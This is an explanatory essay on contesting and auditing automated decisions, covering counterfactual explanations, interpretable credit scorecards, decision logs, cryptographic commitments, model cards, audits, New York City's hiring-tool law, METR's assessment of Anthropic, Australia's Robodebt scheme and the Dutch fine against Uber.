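Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from the ideal one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the warranted one. If a lender refuses a loan to someone with terrible finances who would later have won the lottery and repaid it, the refusal is normatively contestable, but nobody could have known that at the time. A refusal can be unwarranted because the data are wrong (x̃ differs from x) or because the model is wrong (p̂ differs from p).

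The simplest ground for contesting a decision is that it was based on wrong data. A refusal is epistemically contestable if the applicant can prove their true data and the model gives the opposite result when the bank enters them. This assumes that the model is correct, but a bank that denied this would cast doubt on all its other decisions. The applicant whose record contains someone else's missed payment has such a case, because the scorecard gives +1 for the true data. Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to help people find such errors by showing them the data used and letting them try a limited number of other inputs in the model.

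A person can also contest a decision on the ground that equally good models disagree about it. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, changing only details such as the random starting point, and 60 of them refuse an applicant while 40 approve. Either the 60 or the 40 are wrong about this applicant, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues say banks should report this figure to the applicant.

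With this figure, the applicant can show that the result depended on which model the bank happened to pick. That is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it doesn't prove that the bank should lend. The figure isn't the probability that this refusal was wrong, because if refusal is warranted, all 60 models that output a refusal are correct.

The remaining ground is evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating can show a professor earlier drafts of the essay, and a loan applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. A refusal that the model's data justified may no longer be justified once the bank considers the contract. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. In practice this is the hardest ground to use, because the bank has no model that includes the new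 fact. The applicant has to explain why the new job changes their chances of repaying, and the two sides may have to negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out ethical objections, such as that a bank's threshold is too strict or that a factor discriminates. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three types of evidence. The Court of Justice has tied explanations to people's ability to contest decisions, but it has not said that lenders must report how often their other models disagree.

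### Mistakes somewhere nearby

Post-hoc explanations can reveal odd behaviour in a model. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual search showed that it would have approved a loan of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

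If that expectation is right, the tree must be wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344, in which case the bank was right to refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, when a counterfactual contradicts the belief that similar people should get the same decision, it shows at most that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar to the applicant. The same is true of Anchors when the rule it finds for a refusal conflicts with what people think should be enough for approval. LIME shows even less, only that an estimated probability is wrong somewhere nearby, which may not change any decision.

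People's expectations can also be wrong. A lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

An interpretable model has the same problem, because the proofs hold even when the explanation is faithful. In one of Freiesleben and colleagues' examples, LIME matches the model perfectly and shows its output moving in the wrong direction, yet every nearby decision is correct. An applicant who read the bank's decision tree and found that it favoured larger loans would be in the same position.

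A person contesting the decision might do better to challenge the tree as a whole. It had no limit on its depth, grew to 16 levels and classified 68% of test cases correctly. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have been more accurate.

### Different standards of proof

Huang and Grote are less demanding. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke its decision. They distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. By that standard, the applicant who would have got a slightly larger loan might have a case. The bank would have to review the application, though it might still refuse.

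Even so, Huang and Grote find that counterfactuals often don't give people what they need. They examine three ways a decision can go wrong.

The right counterfactual can help a person contest a discriminatory decision. Suppose an employer's model rejected a candidate called Kenji but would have selected him if he had had another year of experience, or if he had been white. Software that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change or the main reason for the rejection.

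Finding such counterfactuals can take many attempts. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if both were. Someone looking for discrimination would therefore have to change characteristics both one at a time and in combination. Five yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 31 ways, and each extra characteristic roughly doubles the number.

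A model that is accurate overall can also rely on a pattern that doesn't fit a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him do that only if he knew enough about diet and his illness to see what was wrong with it.

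Counterfactuals are least efficient at finding errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already low enough. But she would be lucky to receive that counterfactual rather than one about something else. The bank could find the error more easily and reliably by asking her to confirm its records.

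To improve a person's chances of contesting a decision, Huang and Grote would let them put their own questions to the model several times. Behm could have asked whether a better score on the personality test would have got him the job, instead of being told that a PhD would have, which is true but useless to him. Letting people choose the questions also makes it harder for an organisation to pick the explanations that suit it.

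The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since most people wouldn't know what to ask, Huang and Grote also propose caseworkers who know the law, the field and earlier complaints. They suggest giving people a short document that describes the model and the features that affect its output most on average. They admit that all this costs money and don't say how much would be reasonable, but they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works without such support.

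### What the scorecard adds to an appeal

If the bank sends a refused applicant its scorecard, the applicant can answer their own questions about the decision without the bank's help. If they see "recent missed payment: −3" but have never missed a payment, they can work out that their score should be +1 and ask the bank to correct that entry and approve the loan. This is a much more precise request than asking the bank to reconsider.

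The full scorecard can also reveal favourable facts that the bank failed to count. If the file gave the wrong opening date for the applicant's account, they would lose 2 points. A letter listing only the facts held against them might not mention the account, but with the scorecard they could see that the points were missing.

These benefits depend on the bank disclosing the scorecard, and a bank that does so gives the whole model away at once.

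### What the scorecard leaves out

The scorecard shows that the missed payment counted, but not whether it happened. To prove the mistake, the applicant needs the payment record it used, including the date, the account and who reported it. They can then check that record against their bank statements.

Correct data may not end the dispute either. Suppose the applicant did miss the payment, because their employer paid their wages two weeks late. They could offer a letter from the employer as evidence that the model didn't consider. Or they could argue that 3 points is too harsh for one late payment, but they would need to know how often people with a single late payment later default. The bank has those figures, but they aren't on the scorecard. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that contesting a decision requires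 "transparency of rationale" as well as transparency of the system.

Vredenburgh gives an example of a simple rule that was badly wrong. The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they were entitled to benefits. Many people received false debt notices. The rule was easy to understand, which helped people correct mistakes without an explanation of their own notice, but only after campaigners had publicised it.

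An applicant also learns little from a single refusal about whether the bank should use the scorecard at all. That depends on how often the scorecard is wrong, how it affects different groups, and whether its inputs measure what the bank says they do. Huang and Grote treat this as a separate question of justification, which experts have to investigate and developers and deployers have the burden of answering. If the applicant wins the appeal, the bank corrects one record, but it will still refuse other customers whose files contain someone else's missed payment unless it finds out how the mistake happened.

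Publishing the scorecard also doesn't oblige anyone to reply to the applicant. Vredenburgh notes that people denied state benefits can't use an explanation to overturn the decision if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. Where the law gives no right to contest, a bank could publish its scorecard and still ignore an applicant's letter proving that the payment was someone else's.

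## Records, audits and sanctions

A bank that can ignore proof of its own mistake isn't accountable to the applicant, even if its scorecard is easy to read. In a widely used definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, the organisation that has to justify its conduct, and a forum, the body that can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences.

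In the loan example the actor is the bank, and the forum could be a court, a regulator, an ombudsman or a newspaper. Suppose the bank tells a regulator that it refused the applicant because of a missed payment. The regulator asks why the bank used a missed payment from another customer's account, decides that the bank was careless, and orders it to correct its records or fines it. A refusal letter covers only the beginning of this process. The applicant usually can't make the bank answer questions, let alone punish it. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and Bovens requires only that they be possible.

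*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) divides the duty to answer into two parts. The organisation must be able and willing to give its reasons, and the other side must be entitled to ask for them. In one of its examples, a poorly trained personnel officer relies on rating software for a job it doesn't suit, because managers encourage this and leave no time for anything else. The officer can give honest reasons for rejecting a candidate, but not good ones. The candidate has no right to question the managers or the software's developer, who share the responsibility.

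### Decision logs

A forum that wants to question the bank about one refusal needs a record of it. The bank should log everything that shaped the result at the time: the applicant's data, the version of the model, the cut-off and anything an officer changed. An investigator can then rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same.

Many companies don't record enough to explain a past AI decision. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, explain that business software often logs what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the settings or the thresholds. The provider may also have updated the model since, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, and a bank without these records could unknowingly explain the wrong version. A software supplier, a cloud company or the model's developer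 may hold the missing evidence, but the organisation that made the decision has the duty to explain it.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record logs automatically, and deployers will have to keep them for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. These requirements, like the others for high-risk systems, now start in December 2027.

An interpretable model makes a log much easier to use. A complete entry for the four-line scorecard fits in a sentence: recent missed payment, high debt, old account, steady income, scorecard version 3, cut-off 0, score −2. Anyone who has version 3 can redo the sum by hand years later. The bank can repeat a neural network's decision only if it keeps the whole network and software that can still run it. But neither log shows who missed the payment, and neither proves much if the bank can edit it afterwards.

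### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, designed a scheme that would make such editing detectable. It is for organisations that want to keep their rule secret but have to show that they applied the same rule to everyone and didn't invent it afterwards. Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity. Publishing the source code wouldn't establish it, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the organisation actually ran that code.

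The scheme relies on two cryptographic tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, and a simple version is

c = H(rule, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The long random number r prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the rule. The bank publishes c, which reveals nothing about the rule, but the bank can't later find a different rule that produces the same c. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

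The bank would use these tools as follows:

1. Before it takes any applications, it publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data.
3. With each decision, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this result for the committed data.
4. The applicant receives the data and the random number that sealed them, checks that they match the commitment, and runs a program to check the proof.
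5. If there is a dispute, a court or regulator can order the bank to open the first envelope and show it the rule.

If the bank committed in January to deducting 2 points for high debt, then secretly changed this to 4 points in February, it could no longer produce a valid proof for any applicant whose result depended on the change. CK, the Austrian customer whose credit agency showed her a favourable score after a phone company turned her down, could have used such a proof to check whether the agency had applied its usual rule to her.

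The proof doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the data are accurate. The bank can prove that it followed its rule even if the file contains someone else's missed payment. Kroll and colleagues leave it to the body that can inspect the sealed rule to judge its quality, although designers can also prove some properties beforehand, such as that the rule never uses a certain input.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a related method for large language models, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. This would let a customer detect that a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model. The overhead is still high, at 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

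Longer calculations take more computing to prove, so a proof for a four-line scorecard would take little. But a bank with a scorecard that short could publish it, and applicants could check their own results without cryptography. The scheme is most useful to a bank with a good reason for secrecy, such as preventing fraud.

### Documentation and impact assessments

Unlike logs, which cover single decisions, documentation covers the whole system. It is usually a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's data, purpose, performance and limits. Researchers at Google proposed model cards in 2019. A bank considering buying a model can read the card to see whether the model suits the bank's customers.

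In practice, model cards leave out much of what a forum would ask about. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten published cards with 43 documentation requirements drawn from sources that included 26 AI ethics guidelines. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time, and only one gave any details of an audit. The cards focused on the models' capabilities and reliability, and tended to neglect explainability, fairness and users' autonomy.

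Ten cards is a small sample, and many of the missing items would matter little for a model that only generates images. But the sample probably makes the field look better than it is, since five of the cards came from a group that earlier studies had singled out for praise. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the omissions are partly due to the original template, which put ethical considerations in a vague section at the end.

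The documentation for a scorecard can include the model itself, so a reader can check its description of the model against the real thing. Someone still has to write down where the records of past borrowers came from, who chose the cut-off and which customers the bank left out of its tests.

An organisation is supposed to carry out an impact assessment before it uses a system. It describes what it plans to do, who could be harmed and how it will prevent this, and should then decide whether to go ahead, change the plan or stop. The GDPR already requires an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. From December 2027, banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness will also have to examine the effects on fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the results under the AI Act.

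The weakness is that the organisation assesses itself, usually after deciding that it wants the system. Under the GDPR it has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk will remain, and it doesn't have to publish anything. A bank could therefore write a thorough assessment that no forum reads.

An interpretable model helps a bank predict harm more concretely. The four-line scorecard distinguishes only 16 kinds of applicant, so the bank could list the nine it would refuse and count how many past customers in each age group fall into them. With a neural network, the bank can only test samples of applicants, which may miss those who would be harmed.

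### How much an auditor can see

In an outside audit, someone who didn't build or buy the system examines it. The auditor's access to the system limits what they can find out. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) distinguishes seven levels of access, which the table applies to a bank.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What they could check at the bank |
|---|---|---|
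| Process | Checklists and documents only | Whether staff followed the bank's procedures |
| Model | The chance to run the model on invented applicants | Whether an extra missed payment ever lowers the risk |
| Inputs | Real application data as well | Whether the model refuses some groups more often |
| Outputs | Records of who repaid as well | Whether it is equally accurate for each group |
| Parameters | The chance to change settings and retrain | Whether small changes alter many decisions |
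| Objective | The goal the model was trained to achieve | What the bank gave up for accuracy |
| White box | The full model and how it was trained | How the model reaches any output |

Akula and Garibay think process access may be enough when little is at stake. They consider white-box access better suited to internal auditors, because it requires the company to disclose the most. This creates a problem for accountability, since the auditors with the most access work for the company they audit.

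An interpretable model reduces the conflict because the bank can give an outside auditor the whole scorecard on one page. The auditor can then reason about every possible applicant without running thousands of invented ones through the system. But the scorecard doesn't show who applied or who repaid, so the auditor still needs the data for the third and fourth levels. Those data may be more useful than the model for questions of bias.

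Guidelines often call for audits without making clear what auditors are entitled to or what the audits are for. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* examined 16 guidelines and concluded that they should be clearer on both points.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

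The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the employer may then face a discrimination claim.

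For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from only 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

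Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed people who worked with the law, including auditors, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. After industry lobbying, the law's definition of the tools it covered had become so narrow that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and tool vendors, and there was no agreement on who counted as an independent auditor.

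The city's enforcement was weak too. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The fines are also low, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one.

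Requiring employers to use interpretable models would not have fixed any of this. The impact ratio depends only on the tool's results, so it is just as easy to calculate for an opaque tool. Interpretability helps with finding the cause of a gap. If the ratio for women is 0.6, an employer with a scorecard can look for the line responsible, such as points for unbroken employment, and check how the ratio changes without it.

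### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Access also determines what outsiders can learn about the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

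METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another auditor might have interpreted that evidence differently.

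The access still made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared a report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That case would have been hard to make from the public version alone.

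In Bovens's terms, METR could ask questions and pass judgment, but only others could impose consequences. A readable model would have been little help to METR, because it was assessing the company's rate of progress. Such a model would also be little help to a bank's auditor trying to find out who approved the cut-off or why nobody answered a complaint.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which produced the false welfare debts that Vredenburgh describes, shows how long a simple rule can stay in use when the forums around it don't work. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported every fortnight. If the two didn't match, it asked the recipient to explain. When people didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, the government averaged their yearly income over the fortnights.

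Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (These figures are invented.) A worker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights, the worker has no income and correctly receives the full benefit. The yearly income is $13,000, or $500 a fortnight when averaged over 26 fortnights. The calculation for the debt is then

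0.5 × (500 − 100) × 13 = $2,600

The worker owes nothing but gets a bill for $2,600. Journalists, lawyers and campaigners publicly explained the flaw within months of the first large wave of letters in 2016, but the government kept using the method until November 2019.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averaged income might not be lawful. The proposal that went to the Cabinet nevertheless indicated that no new legislation was necessary. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had received a briefing in early 2015 that included his department's advice that the law would have to change. The Royal Commission found that he allowed the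 Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the proposal now contradicted that advice, a finding he rejects. The government therefore had something like an impact assessment that correctly identified the legal problem, but the proposal that the Cabinet approved omitted the warning.

Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended improvements to how it worked, but didn't declare it unlawful. The Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the investigation. An auditor who depends on the organisation for evidence can be misled even about a very simple rule.

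The appeals failed in a different way, because people won them but the rulings didn't help other recipients. In 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove that someone owed a debt. The department didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, but it didn't apply them to anyone else either. Other recipients couldn't cite the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. An appeal body provides a remedy only to the person who complains, so unless it can order the organisation to look for similar cases, the organisation can resolve the few complaints it receives and treat everyone else as before.

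The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, a recipient, took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was invalid. When the court approved a settlement for a larger group in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

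Few individuals faced consequences. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had left.

Kroll's scheme would not have exposed Robodebt, because the government applied its rule consistently and could have supplied a valid proof with every false debt. To address the actual weaknesses, the Royal Commission recommended a clear route for people to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how the decisions work, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to monitor and audit them. An interpretable rule makes publication and plain explanation easier, but review and auditing need people with the power to stop a department.

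### The Uber fine

A forum that reaches a judgment has to be able to enforce it. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that between 2018 and 2022 the company had deactivated drivers' accounts through fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The decision cites Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR.

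CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator that worked on the case, says there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The software suspended drivers temporarily if it suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently if their customer ratings were low.

Uber disputes this. In the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling (2026) quotes the company as calling the fine disproportionate. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

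Uber was in breach because nobody reviewed its removal of drivers whose ratings stayed too low, and because it didn't properly inform drivers. The authority didn't need to show that Uber's software was hard to understand. The rule was simple enough to publish in one sentence. A bank that automatically refuses loans using a readable scorecard could also break the law if it gave applicants no access to a human.

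The fine is large enough for a company to take seriously. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. But it came six years after the drivers' complaint and four years after the end of the period it covers. Uber has appealed, so there is no final ruling. PPC Land also cites an analysis from May 2026 in which close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge.

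A fine doesn't compensate the drivers either. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that had helped them request data about the decisions, told Sterling that it was preparing a class action for compensation. The drivers' requests for information eventually led to the investigation, so information did start the process that Bovens describes, but finishing it took 171 complainants, two associations and two national regulators.

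An interpretable model can make a sanction more precise. Suppose a regulator finds that the scorecard takes off too many points for a single late payment. The bank can correct that line, run its logged applications through the new version and list everyone it should have approved. If the bank used a neural network, it could retrain the network and rerun the old applications, but many decisions might change for reasons unconnected with late payments, and the regulator couldn't easily tell which refusals the fault had caused.

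### People without a remedy

Most people harmed by an automated decision have no campaign supporting them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026), concluded that British law on AI was "patchy and confused" after an inquiry with more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. Several regulators handle parts of the problem but none coordinates them, and the committee expects that some people will be harmed and get no redress as a result. Often they don't know that an organisation has used AI in a way that affects them. PPC Land reports a similar lack of awareness in the Netherlands, where nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

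The Joint Committee on Human Rights also objects that companies that develop AI systems can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to find faults. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, and calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and strong sanctions.

Who is best placed to find a fault depends partly on the model. If a bank buys a scorecard that its staff can read, they can spot an unreasonable line before the bank uses the scorecard, and a court could fairly blame the bank for not looking. If the provider keeps the model secret, the bank can test the results but can't inspect the rule, and the provider may be the only party that could have found the fault. The bank should then at least insist on a contract that provides the model version, the thresholds and the records behind each score, because otherwise it won't have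 the evidence to answer the regulator's questions.
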